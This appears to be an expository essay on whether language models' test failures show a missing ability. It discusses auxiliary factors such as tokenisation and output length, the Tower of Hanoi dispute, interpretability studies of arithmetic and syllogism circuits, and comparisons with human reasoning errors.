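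Some of Hu and Frank's tests became more lenient when they reduced the demands, although they say that this makes a test purer, not more lenient. In one of their problems, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the price of the coat is $3, but the right one is $1.50. In the low-demand version, a model passed if it gave the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one. Small models gave right answers a slightly higher probability than tempting ones, but they gave strange answers a much higher probability than either. They could therefore pass without being able to solve the problem.

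The grammar test has a milder form of this weakness. "That chairs" is a rare pair of words, so a model that only tracked which words often appear next to each other could choose the right sentence. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", that method gives the wrong answer, because "holds" has to agree with "man", not "cabinets".

In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021), Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on sentences like this. The models almost always chose the right verb when "man" came directly before it. When three words separated the two, the models were wrong more than half the time if "man" was singular and the other two nouns were plural. The same group had already tested Italian speakers in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network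 Language Models and Humans* (2020). The speakers also found such sentences hard but stayed above chance. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models were poor at processing sentence structure.

But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. Andrew Lampinen noticed this in 2023 and added a few examples to the prompt. Millière and Rathkopf report that language models then did at least as well as people, even on sentences with deeper nesting than anyone had tested on people. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have started out no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

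The examples might have taught the models the task instead of revealing an ability they already had. That seems unlikely, since a handful of sentences is very little to learn English agreement from and the models also handled deeper nesting. Lampinen used much larger models than GPT-2, so the result doesn't show that GPT-2 had the ability, but it does undermine the claim that people can handle these sentences and language models in general can't.

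It is unclear whether models miscount letters because of how they receive text or because they have trouble counting. Grzankowski and colleagues attribute failures on "strawberry" to tokens, which hide the letters from the model. If that were the whole explanation, models shouldn't be able to spell, but GPT-4 spelled McCoy and colleagues' single-token words almost perfectly. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that models could recognise which letters a word contains and that their errors rose most with the number of letters that occur more than once. That looks more like trouble with counting. A model may be like someone who hears a word and has to count its letters without writing it down. Researchers can test both explanations by putting spaces between the letters, so that the model receives them separately. If it still miscounts,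 tokens aren't the cause of those errors.

### Does the model have room to work?

A standard language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token it produces. Millière and Rathkopf cite mathematical results showing that such a model can't solve many problems that need a long chain of steps if it has to answer at once. If it writes out the steps, it can use each result in the next one. A wrong answer without written steps may therefore show only that the problem needed more steps than the model could do without writing them out.

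Written steps also change the model's input, so they might help by cueing similar solutions. An experiment by Geiping and colleagues (2025), which Millière and Rathkopf describe, avoids this problem. Their model, Huginn-0125, can repeat part of its internal calculation a chosen number of times before it produces a word. In one test sentence, someone makes lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars and has to get larger jars because something was too big. With the same prompt and weights, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big after few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more. One sentence with two possible answers proves little, but the model's scores on reasoning tests also rose with the number of repetitions.

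Solving a problem quickly can be part of being good at mental arithmetic, but it isn't part of understanding multiplication. The model also produces the extra steps itself, whereas Pi and colleagues added the hints to their false-belief stories.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, reported that reasoning models sometimes failed completely on long puzzles, even with room to work through them. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

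To move $n$ disks, one moves the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the other $n-1$ on top of it. If $T(n)$ is the number of moves, then

$$T(n) = 2\,T(n-1) + 1, \qquad T(1) = 1, \qquad \text{so} \quad T(n) = 2^n - 1 .$$

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 7 moves with three disks, 255 with eight and 1,023 with ten. The method is the same for any number of disks, so someone who understands it for three also understands it for ten.

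The models had to list every move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on small towers, but their accuracy fell to zero at around ten disks. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of their token allowance left. Many readers took this as proof that reasoning models don't really reason.

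Within days, Alex Lawsen published a reply called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written with the model Claude Opus. Lawsen later said it had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but two of its objections deserve an answer. The first was that the full list of moves is too long for a model to write. If a move takes about ten tokens, the solution for ten disks takes roughly 10,000, and the Apple team allowed 64,000. That limit would rule out a complete answer from about 13 disks upwards, but it can't explain failures at eight or ten. *The Illusion of Thinking* also reports that the models stopped well short of their limits.

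Length matters in another way, because a single wrong move spoils the whole answer. A solver with an independent 99% chance of getting each move right will solve five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28% of the time and eight disks 8% of the time. With ten disks, its chance is about one in 30,000. Its scores collapse as disks are added, although it is no worse at any single move. These accumulating errors don't explain why the models wrote less reasoning on harder puzzles, so they are probably only part of the reason the models failed.

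The other objection was about a river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the Apple team scored the models as failing. Those failures are not evidence of a missing ability, because any solver would fail. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

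*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, retested both puzzles in July 2025. On river crossings that have a solution, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. This is less impressive than it sounds, because with a boat that holds four, one can keep taking two pairs over and bringing one back without separating any partners. On the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers let models give the solution in stages rather than all at once. The models still ran into trouble at around eight disks, which is good evidence that output length wasn't the main cause.

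Lawsen's reply proposed a different way to avoid the length problem, which was to ask models for a short program that prints the moves. Models could write one for 15 disks. But this program is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could reproduce it from memory without understanding the puzzle.

Meyerson and colleagues came closer to isolating the cause in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025). They asked GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model, for one move at a time. Each request included the current position and the strategy, and the system took a vote among several answers. It made all 1,048,575 moves correctly and solved the puzzle with 20 disks. Because the model received the strategy, the result doesn't show that it could have found one. But the Apple team had also put a solution method in the prompt, and their models failed at about the same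 point as they had without it. The short requests and the voting probably made the difference, because they removed the need to carry out a long procedure without a mistake.

The collapse is therefore good evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a long procedure in one go, which is a serious weakness in a system that people want to leave working alone for hours. But the collapse is weak evidence that the models didn't understand the puzzle, since a person who understands it perfectly could easily make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves.

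### Can any failure be excused?

A critic can object that this way of thinking would let no result count against a model. When a model gets a sum wrong, its defenders blame the way the numbers were split into tokens. If it still fails after that is fixed, they blame the prompt, then the lack of written steps. Someone clever enough will always find another auxiliary factor.

Anyone who attributes a failure to an auxiliary factor, rather than to a missing ability, should test that explanation in a way that could prove it wrong. They should name the factor before the next test, then remove it and leave the rest of the task unchanged. If the factor caused the failure, a model with the ability should now succeed. A system without the ability should still fail. If it succeeds, the change has made the test too easy.

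An example with invented figures shows why both conditions matter. Suppose an observer is 80% confident that a model has an ability. Suppose also that a model with the ability would pass 90% of the time after the researchers remove the factor.

| If a model without the ability would pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 97% | 31% |
| 80% of the time | 82% | 67% |

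In the first case, we can learn a lot from the retest whether the model passes or fails, and a failure is strong evidence that it lacks the ability because the original excuse no longer applies. In the second, the change helps the model so much that a pass is almost no evidence that it has the ability.

Lampinen's retest meets this standard fairly well. It supplied the missing practice with a few examples, which were unlikely to be enough for a system that couldn't handle nested sentences at all. The low-demand version of the coat problem meets the standard poorly, because small models could pass it without solving anything. The request for a Tower of Hanoi program also meets it poorly. Webb and colleagues' retest with scrambled alphabets meets it only partly, because it removed two possible factors at once.

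Sometimes an ability still doesn't appear after a suspected obstacle is removed. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but this could be because of the shape of their throats. As Firestone recounts, researchers removed that factor by teaching American Sign Language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who lived with a human family. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This made the case against chimpanzees' capacity for language much stronger than it had been when based only on their failure to speak.

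Firestone gives an example of machines that failed in the same way. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all nine scored at or near chance. Difficulty seeing the shapes couldn't explain the failure, and neither could the answer options, since there were only two. On one of the problems, people needed six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million.

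Kim and colleagues interpreted this result as a fundamental inability of networks without feedback connections, which send signals back to earlier stages of processing. But Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) reported in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that such connections might not be necessary. A failure that persists in every retest is strong evidence about the systems that failed, but it doesn't show that every system built on the same principles will fail.

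When a factor can't be removed, such as the limits of human memory, an explanation based on it should at least predict which tasks will go wrong, as Chomsky's did for the two kinds of sentence. Someone who blames a model's failure on tokens should be able to say which words it will miscount. If the errors fall on other words, they should give up that explanation.

### What does a fair comparison with people require?

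Researchers often judge a model's error by asking whether people would have made it too. That comparison helps only if the model and people had a similar chance to succeed. Firestone gives three ways to make the comparison fairer: put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits them.

A fair comparison between people and models doesn't require identical conditions. A spoken explanation of the task may be enough for a person, while a model trained only to continue text may need some examples. But the two should have equal information about what they have to do. Lakretz and colleagues' comparison was unfair because the people had practised and the models hadn't.

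A fair comparison can also require putting people at a disadvantage they wouldn't normally have. Someone playing the Tower of Hanoi can look at the pegs after every move, but the models the Apple team tested had to keep track of the position through text. To match that, people would have to write out all the moves with no pegs in front of them, and one slip would count as a complete failure.

People and models also have to be scored the same way. Buckner's *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses the term "anthropofabulation" for measuring other systems against an inflated picture of human ability. A researcher who excuses people's wrong answers as carelessness but counts a model's as ignorance will find a difference even if both gave the same answers. Researchers can avoid this by testing people on the same items, as Fascendini and colleagues did with altered riddles,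 and comparing the model's score with the human score instead of with 100%.

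## Can a model's internal workings show whether it has the ability?

Some failures have causes inside the model that rewording the question may not remove. Suppose two models each get 90% of three-digit sums right. One has a method that works for any sum, but remembered answers sometimes interfere with it. The other has hundreds of narrow rules that together miss a tenth of the sums. Both might fail on the same sums, in which case a test of three-digit sums couldn't tell the models apart.

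Millière and Rathkopf call the first model's trouble mechanistic interference. They compare it to a bilingual child doing badly on a vocabulary test because words from the other language intrude. The first model's mistakes are weak evidence that it can't add, while the second model's are much better evidence that it never had a general method. A researcher may have to look inside the models to tell the two cases apart.

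### Finding the parts and changing them

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and neurons, which respond to patterns in their input. Researchers can often read a fact from the activity of these components, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Millière and Buckner point out that this doesn't prove the model uses the fact. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the output changes too.

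Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, did this with simple arithmetic. They recorded Llama 3 8B's activity on one problem, such as "21 + 17 =". Then they ran the model on another, such as "226 − 68 =", but replaced the activity of one part with that part's activity from the first problem. If the swap makes 158 less likely or 38 more likely, the part matters to the answer.

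Researchers also switch off parts of a model, or hold them at their average activity. A circuit is a set of parts that produces some behaviour. It is necessary if the behaviour gets worse without it, and sufficient if the behaviour continues when only the circuit is left running.

### A general method behind memorised answers

The clearest case of interference comes from a very small network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer network to add modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the total reaches 113 or more. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 13. There are 12,769 such sums, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the rest jumped to nearly 100%.

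The researchers worked out the method from the network's weights. It treats the numbers as points on a circle, like the hours on a clock. To add $a$ and $b$, it turns by $a$ and then by $b$, and going past the top of the circle takes care of subtracting 113. It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$\sum_{k} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right).$$

Every term equals 1 when $c$ is right. With $k = 1$ alone, the numbers on either side of the right answer would score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to be reliable. The network instead combined five values of $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2. The network did no better than chance when the researchers removed these five components, but removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

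They could then follow how the method developed during training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network mostly memorised answers. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it developed the general method but still did poorly on new sums. It began to get new sums right only after that, as a training rule that favours small weights removed the memorised answers. A test on new sums after 9,000 passes would have shown little sign of the general method, although much of it was already in place.

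*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the general method as "heavily hampered" by noise from the memorised one, and Millière and Rathkopf treat this as a case of ability hidden by interference. That seems mostly right, but the network's predictions from the general method alone were still improving in the last phase, so interference probably wasn't the only reason it had failed. It is also unclear how often this happens in large language models, which learn many tasks at once. Even this network didn't find the general method unless its training discouraged large weights or imposed a similar constraint.

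### Logic and stored beliefs

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for interference in a model trained on ordinary text. They gave GPT-2 Medium the start of a syllogism: "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The model passes if it gives C a higher probability than B.

Given "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", a circuit in the model reaches C by correcting an early mistake. Some attention heads first copy the opening premise, which favours B. Others detect that B has occurred twice, and a later head suppresses B. A last group carries C to the end of the text. For syllogisms made of letters, this circuit was both necessary and sufficient. It also worked when the letters were replaced with numbers, or "All … are" with "Each … is".

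With real words, the result depended on whether the premises were true. For "All men are humans. All humans are mortal", the circuit alone recovered most of the model's performance. For "All pilots are people. All people are blond", the circuit was still necessary but no longer sufficient. Kim and colleagues conclude that knowledge from pretraining contaminates the reasoning, and Millière and Buckner say that world knowledge can override the circuit.

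The evidence for an override is weaker than it sounds. If the other heads had only been interfering, silencing them should have helped, but on false premises the circuit alone did worse than the whole model. This may be because the researchers silenced only heads. Neurons hold much of a model's factual knowledge, so stored beliefs could still have interfered. Another of their tests supports an override more directly. Replacing "pilots" with a different word shouldn't affect the choice between "people" and "blond", but such changes weakened the model's preference for the right answer, though by very different amounts from one item to the next. The same change made almost no difference in items that used letters instead of words.

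GPT-2 Medium also had little syllogistic ability that blocking the circuit could remove. It chose the right term in 67% of syllogisms of the form above, where guessing would get 50%, and reached 60% on only four of the 15 valid forms. Only valid forms were tested, so we don't know what the circuit does with an invalid one such as "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are". Suppressing the repeated term might produce C there too, even though that conclusion doesn't follow.

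A similar circuit appears in Llama 3.2 1B, which correctly answered 100% of the syllogisms with letters, 81% of those with true premises and 70% of those with false ones. On these figures, nearly two thirds of the 30-point drop came from replacing letters with words, and the rest from making the premises false.

Researchers have since tried to reduce the effect of beliefs. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) lists several approaches, including steering a model's internal activity and passing the logic to a separate program. If steering worked, it would be better evidence that beliefs had been blocking an ability the model already had, because a separate program can reach the right conclusion even if the model can't reason.

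### Arithmetic from many small rules

Nikankin and colleagues found that the way models do arithmetic is closer to the second model in the opening example. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to answer the arithmetic problems correctly. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it made the numbers in that range more likely. The problem 226 − 68 fits several such patterns, and their small effects add up to make 158 the most likely answer.

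To check this, the researchers took one pattern at a time and switched off all the neurons that responded to it. Accuracy on sums that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other sums fell less. They conclude that the model uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised table.

They also asked why the model gets some sums wrong. More of the neurons were relevant to the failed sums than to the solved ones, so the errors don't come from too few rules applying. But together those neurons pushed slightly less towards the right answer. A neuron for even numbers, for instance, may respond to most of them and miss a few.

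A general method could still have been present but blocked, as in Nanda and colleagues' network. To look for one, Nikankin and colleagues examined another model, Pythia 6.9B, at several points in its training. At every point, switching off 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought its accuracy close to zero. This is fairly good evidence that the model had no second method it could use instead. In other cases, though, a general method can replace narrow rules. Millière and Buckner describe a network that learned to trace variables through short programs (if a = 5, b = a and c = b, what is c?). It began with shallow rules and ended with a procedure that worked whatever the variables were called.

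Narrow rules can also add up to a general method. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One mechanism estimates that the total is near 92, and another works out that it ends in 5. Only 95 ends in 5 and is within five of 92. Combining the two would give the right answer to every sum if the estimate were always less than five off and the last digit always right. The network that adds modulo 113 also combines five scores. Llama's rules therefore fall short of a general method because they leave gaps, not because there are many of them.

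Newer work hasn't settled which description fits language models in general. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) adds quantity comparison to the tasks that models do with heuristics. But *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that some studies find more orderly mechanisms, such as pathways that handle a sum digit by digit, and says that a unified account "remains open". The answer may depend on the model. Llama 3 receives a number like 226 as a single token, and Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model given each digit separately might learn a different method.

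### Where an irrelevant clause does its damage

In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (September 2026), Qu and Gomes traced one of the best-known failures to a particular stage of a model's processing. They studied how Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, solves school word problems. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each.

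| Stage | Ends at layer | Result for Janet's eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracting from the story | 22 | Some are produced, some are used, the rest are sold |
| Planning the operations | 36 | $(x - y - z) \times u$ |
| Filling in the numbers | 40 | $(16 - 3 - 4) \times 2$ |
| Computing | 80 | 18 |

The researchers drew most of these boundaries from what they could read in the model's activity. For example, they could no longer detect words from the story at layer 22, and the numbers appeared at layer 40. They couldn't read the plan directly, so they located that stage by swapping activity between problems that needed different operations.

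They then added either an irrelevant clause, like the one about the smaller kiwis, or harmless filler of the same length. With written reasoning, the model solved 95.0% of the original problems, 94.1% with filler that contained no numbers, 89.8% with filler that contained the same numbers as the irrelevant clause, and 78.0% with the clause itself. The extra length therefore lowered accuracy by about 1 point and the stray numbers by about 4 more. The remaining 12 points, about two thirds of the total drop, came from the clause's apparent relevance to the problem.

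To find where the damage occurred, Qu and Gomes took 346 pairs in which the model succeeded with the filler and failed with the clause. They replaced its activity on the failed question with its activity on the matching filler version. Up to layer 22, this fully undid the damage. By layer 36, it undid only about a tenth of it, so the wrong plan must have formed between those layers.

They also identified 297 attention heads in those layers that affect whether the model uses the clause. Switching all of them off reduced accuracy on problems the model normally solves to 2%, while switching off as many random heads from other layers left accuracy at 98%. The mistakes were also of the expected kind. One problem says that fog takes 398 minutes to cover every 3 miles of a 42-mile city, so covering the whole city takes 5,572 minutes. The model answered 398 with the 297 heads off. When the random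 heads were off instead, it used the right method but made an arithmetic error, answering 5,570.

The result most relevant to blocked ability came from 134 of these heads, which make the model less likely to take up the clause. When the researchers doubled the output of these heads, the model solved 51% of the problems it had failed. The doubling added no information about the problems, so the model must already have had what it needed to solve many of them. But doubling the output of random heads also fixed 19% of the failures, which suggests that some were so marginal that almost any disturbance could reverse them. The researchers had also chosen the 134 heads by studying failures from the same set, so the 51% may be higher than it would be on new problems. In two smaller models, the advantage over random heads was smaller.

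These findings are hard to reconcile with Mirzadeh and colleagues' suggestion that models merely copy steps from similar problems. But they don't show that the model misunderstood the clause, since a model that took it as a hint would also make the wrong plan. Qu and Gomes chose clauses plausible enough to distract and checked only a sample of the problems by hand, so a few of the plans they counted as wrong may have followed from reasonable readings.

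### Does the method have to be human?

The network that adds by turning around five circles at once uses a method nobody learns at school. Kim and colleagues say their circuit also works differently from an expert, who would apply rules of inference. Concluding from these differences that neither network can really do its task would be what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a method unlike the human one can't be general, however well it works. They accept that research has to start from human abilities, which are the only undisputed examples, but they think those abilities should guide the search for others rather than serve as a list of requirements.

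Some methods of getting the right answers still don't count as the ability to add. A table of every sum of two numbers below 1,000 would have a million entries and never make a mistake within its range, but it wouldn't include 1,000 + 1. Millière and Rathkopf deny that a model using such a table could add, because it couldn't deal with new cases. Nanda and colleagues' network does well by that test, since it saw 30% of the sums and could answer nearly all the others, which a table of the training sums couldn't do.

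But the same network can't add modulo 114, because the number 113 is built into its weights. By contrast, a child who understands a 12-hour clock can learn to use a 24-hour one. Beckmann and Queloz still credit the network with understanding a principle. They call this understanding crystallised, meaning that it is fixed when training ends, and distinguish it from fluid understanding, which involves finding new principles as they are needed. Whether or not one accepts these terms, the network would completely fail a test with altered rules, although it has a general method for the task it learned. A model's failure in base 9 therefore doesn't prove that its answers in base 10 came from memory.

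How general a method has to be is unclear even when researchers agree about what is inside a network. Othello-GPT learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers could read the position of the discs from its activity, and when they changed the stored colour of a disc, it chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. Later work found that it tracks the board with a large collection of local rules, such as one that applies only when someone plays on square A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Millière and Buckner use the first finding as evidence that the network has a model of the board, and the second as a reason to doubt that the model is coherent.

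Even for addition modulo 113, researchers can describe a network's method in more than one way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier researchers found different circuits when they changed the training settings, but argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies them. Researchers have no agreed threshold for how much detail to ignore when deciding whether two circuits use the same method, or for how many gaps a method can have and still count as general.

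## Do people's own systematic errors undermine the inference?

GPT-2's circuit for syllogisms worked less well when the premises were false, and people also reason worse when a problem conflicts with what they believe. Many other mistakes that critics hold against language models have human counterparts. Millière and Buckner describe a common reply to the inference from failure, which is that people make similar mistakes and we still consider them able to reason. Step by step, the reply is:

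1. People make errors of a certain kind.
2. The people who make them understand what they are reasoning about.
3. So a system that understands can make errors of that kind.
4. Language models make errors of that kind.
5. So those errors don't show that language models lack understanding.

A critic can deny that those people fully understand, or that the models' errors are of the same kind. Even a critic who accepts both claims can resist the conclusion, because the argument shows only that a system with understanding *can* make the error, not how often it would. Frequent errors could still be evidence against understanding, just as a driver who misses half of all red lights probably isn't careful.

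The human error rate can serve as an estimate of $P(F \mid A)$, the probability that a system with the ability fails. Suppose an observer is 80% confident that a model has the ability, and a model without it would always fail. One failure by the model should lower the observer's confidence only to 78% if people with the ability fail 90% of the time, but to 44% if they fail 20% of the time. This assumes that a model with the ability would fail about as often as people with it do, which is the weakest part of the argument because models and people have different limits.

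### Errors that many people make

In a task the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose the D, but they choose the 3 much more often than the 7, although nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, cite a study in which even academic mathematicians got less than half of such problems right.

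People do much better when the rule is familiar. If the cards stand for customers in a bar and show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16", many more people correctly turn over "beer" and "16" to check for underage drinking. Psychologists call this a content effect, meaning that a problem's subject matter changes people's accuracy even though its logical form stays the same.

Beliefs have a similar effect on how people judge syllogisms. Suppose that all students read, and that some readers write essays. Many people conclude that some students write essays. The argument is invalid, because the readers who write essays might not include any students. If the second premise is instead that some readers are professors, fewer people conclude that some students are professors, although the argument has the same form. In a 1983 experiment that Lampinen and colleagues describe, people accepted invalid arguments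 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

Grzankowski and colleagues add an example from memory research. People who study a list such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream" often report, confidently but wrongly, that it contained "sleep". Grzankowski and colleagues also discuss the question of how many animals Moses took on the ark. Early or small language models often answered "two", as people do.

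Some errors survive even when people know the rule and have plenty of time. The psychologist Gary Lupyan found in *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013) that some educated adults call 798 an odd number, including people who can state exactly what makes a number even. A sizeable minority think 400 is more even than 798. UW-Madison's *Even or odd* (2013) describes another of Lupyan's experiments, in which people considered a contest open only to grandmothers, all with the same chance of winning. They tended to think a 68-year-old with six grandchildren was more likely to win than a 39-year-old with one newborn grandchild.

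People can make these errors and still understand. Someone who calls 798 odd, but can state the rule and sorts most numbers correctly, understands even numbers by any ordinary standard. Falsely remembering "sleep" itself depends on knowing what the other words mean, since someone who didn't speak the language would have no reason to think of it.

The card task is less clear. Someone who solves it for drinkers but not for letters grasps conditional rules only in familiar cases. The working sense of understanding requires right answers across the cases, so one could reasonably call this person's understanding partial. A critic who says so can still treat failure as evidence of limited understanding, in people as well as models. But then a model with the same pattern of errors would also have partial understanding rather than none.

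### Content effects in models

Lampinen and colleagues tested almost 1,000 people and five models, including Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, on the card task, syllogisms and a simpler inference task. They wrote new items so that the models couldn't have memorised the answers.

On syllogisms, the people and all five models were more accurate when logic and belief pointed to the same answer. Both groups' main error was calling an argument valid because its conclusion was believable. On the card task, the people and three of the models did clearly better with realistic rules, and the other two models showed weaker signs of the same effect. The simpler task was to complete sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then". The people and the models all did well on it, and content made no detectable difference to accuracy.

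The similarity extended to individual items. Syllogisms that people found hard tended to be hard for the models too, and the models were less confident about problems that people took longer to answer.

The people and the models also differed. Each participant had to choose exactly two of the four cards, so guessing would be right one time in six. Participants did not do significantly better than that overall, while the models generally did. Participants tended to pick the two cards that the rule mentions. The models made this mistake less often, but more often chose a card like the F, to which the rule doesn't apply. Some of these differences shrank when the researchers scored the models' answers in another way, so they are weak evidence that the models reason differently.

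Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible origins for the content effects. The models may have copied human errors from their training text, or favouring believable conclusions may help them predict text, since most text describes believable things. A model that copied the errors could make them even without the human ability to reason. So a shared pattern of errors can weaken the evidence against understanding, but it isn't evidence for understanding.

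### Soup on the table

People also make mistakes about everyday situations, which are less artificial than logic puzzles. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) compared 142 people with 46 models on 433 short scenarios, each with two possible answers. The people were right 71% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%.

Changing one word often caused errors. If the soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, people and models say that the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table instead, it should get colder, but both often get this wrong. People did well on the reverse question, in which they were told that the soup got colder and had to say where it was.

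The table shows results for eight of the 11 types of question. Gemma 4 12B is the Google model whose answers most closely matched people's. Its preference is the logarithm of the odds it gave to the right answer over the wrong one, so a negative number means it favoured the wrong answer.

| Type of question | Example, with the right answer | People right (%) | Gemma's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
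| An action changes something | Ali pours water into a cup, and it gets wet | 92 | 15.7 |
| An action moves something | Ali tilts one side of a seesaw down, and the other goes up | 88 | 12.0 |
| An action changes nothing | Ali fills the sink, and a glass on the table stays dry | 79 | 2.7 |
| Front and back, far away | Ali has Chicago behind him and turns around, so it is in front | 75 | 4.5 |
| An action moves nothing | Ali bumps the lamp, and the wine doesn't spill | 70 | −1.0 |
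| Left and right, nearby | A painting is on Ali's left, and he turns left, so it is in front | 67 | 1.3 |
| Compass directions, far away | Chicago is north of Ali, who turns around, and it is still north | 64 | −2.5 |
| Compass directions, nearby | A box is east of Ali, who turns around, and it is still east | 58 | −7.3 |

The questions rank in almost the same order of difficulty for Gemma as for people. Gemma was the closest match out of dozens of models, so singling it out exaggerates the similarity, but questions that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the open models in general. The similarity was weaker for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, because they avoided many of the mistakes that people made.

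Not all of these questions support the premise that people understand what they get wrong. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that adults often misunderstand compass directions, so some of the people who failed the compass questions may have lacked the knowledge to answer them.

Other answers may not be errors. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people said that the coffee would get colder. When the coffee was replaced with stew, less than 1% said that the stew would get colder. Guessing or carelessness can't produce a score that low when there are only two options, so nearly everyone must have interpreted the question the same way. They may have assumed that Ali was about to heat the stew, since a story rarely mentions a stove for no reason and the instructions asked for the most likely word. The same explanation could apply to a model that answers "warmer",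 just as it could to models that subtracted the smaller kiwis.

Studdiford and Lupyan also tested whether people's errors were due to carelessness. They gave the questions to a second group, then repeated those that each person had got wrong. (This group had 70 people according to the main text, but 49 according to the methods section.) The odds of an error the second time were about 3.8 times as high if the person had made an error the first time. This figure is hard to interpret because, if only the missed questions were repeated, there were no others to compare them with. More convincingly, people wrote justifications for their wrong answers after the second attempt, which they would be unlikely to do if they had pressed the wrong key.

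### Does the likeness go deeper than behaviour?

Studdiford and Lupyan examined the attention heads of 15 open models to find out why models make human-like errors. They took a question about a painting to the north of Ali and swapped in each head's activity from a slightly different question. Replacing "north" with "south" changes the right answer, while replacing the painting with a mountain does not. They called a head abstraction-sensitive if changing the direction altered its effect on the answer more than changing the object did, and content-sensitive if the reverse was true.

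Switching off the most content-sensitive attention heads quickly made a model's pattern of answers less like people's. Switching off the most abstraction-sensitive heads affected this similarity less than switching off heads at random. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models resemble people because they match patterns, and that people's everyday reasoning probably relies heavily on pattern matching too.

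The experiment supports the claim about the models better than the claim about people. Studdiford and Lupyan swapped activity only inside models, and people could make the same errors for different reasons. Removing the content-sensitive heads also reduced the models' accuracy more than removing the other heads did, so general damage may explain part of the drop in their likeness to people. Studdiford and Lupyan could not look inside GPT-5.2, so they don't know whether the same explanation holds for it.

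They accept that both people and models may also have abstract knowledge of how the world works. Millière and Buckner similarly describe human thought as a mixture of general rules and associations tied to particular content, with the associations sometimes helping the rules and sometimes interfering with them. If so, finding that a system matches patterns does not rule out that it also has a general rule.

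### Do people see their mistakes?

A critic can answer that people often recognise an error when someone points it out. Studdiford and Lupyan themselves say that a person who gets the painting question wrong can step back and see the mistake. If so, we have evidence of people's understanding that doesn't depend on their first answer, and we may have no such evidence for a model. This is a good objection to excusing a model's errors on the same grounds as a person's.

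But people don't always recover so easily. Lampinen and colleagues offered some participants a bonus for solving the card task, and it made no significant difference. The slowest 15% of participants did better than chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones, and they may simply have been better or more careful reasoners. Some people call 798 odd even without time pressure. Being able to reflect is clearly not enough to prevent these mistakes, though these results don't show what would happen if someone explained the mistakes.

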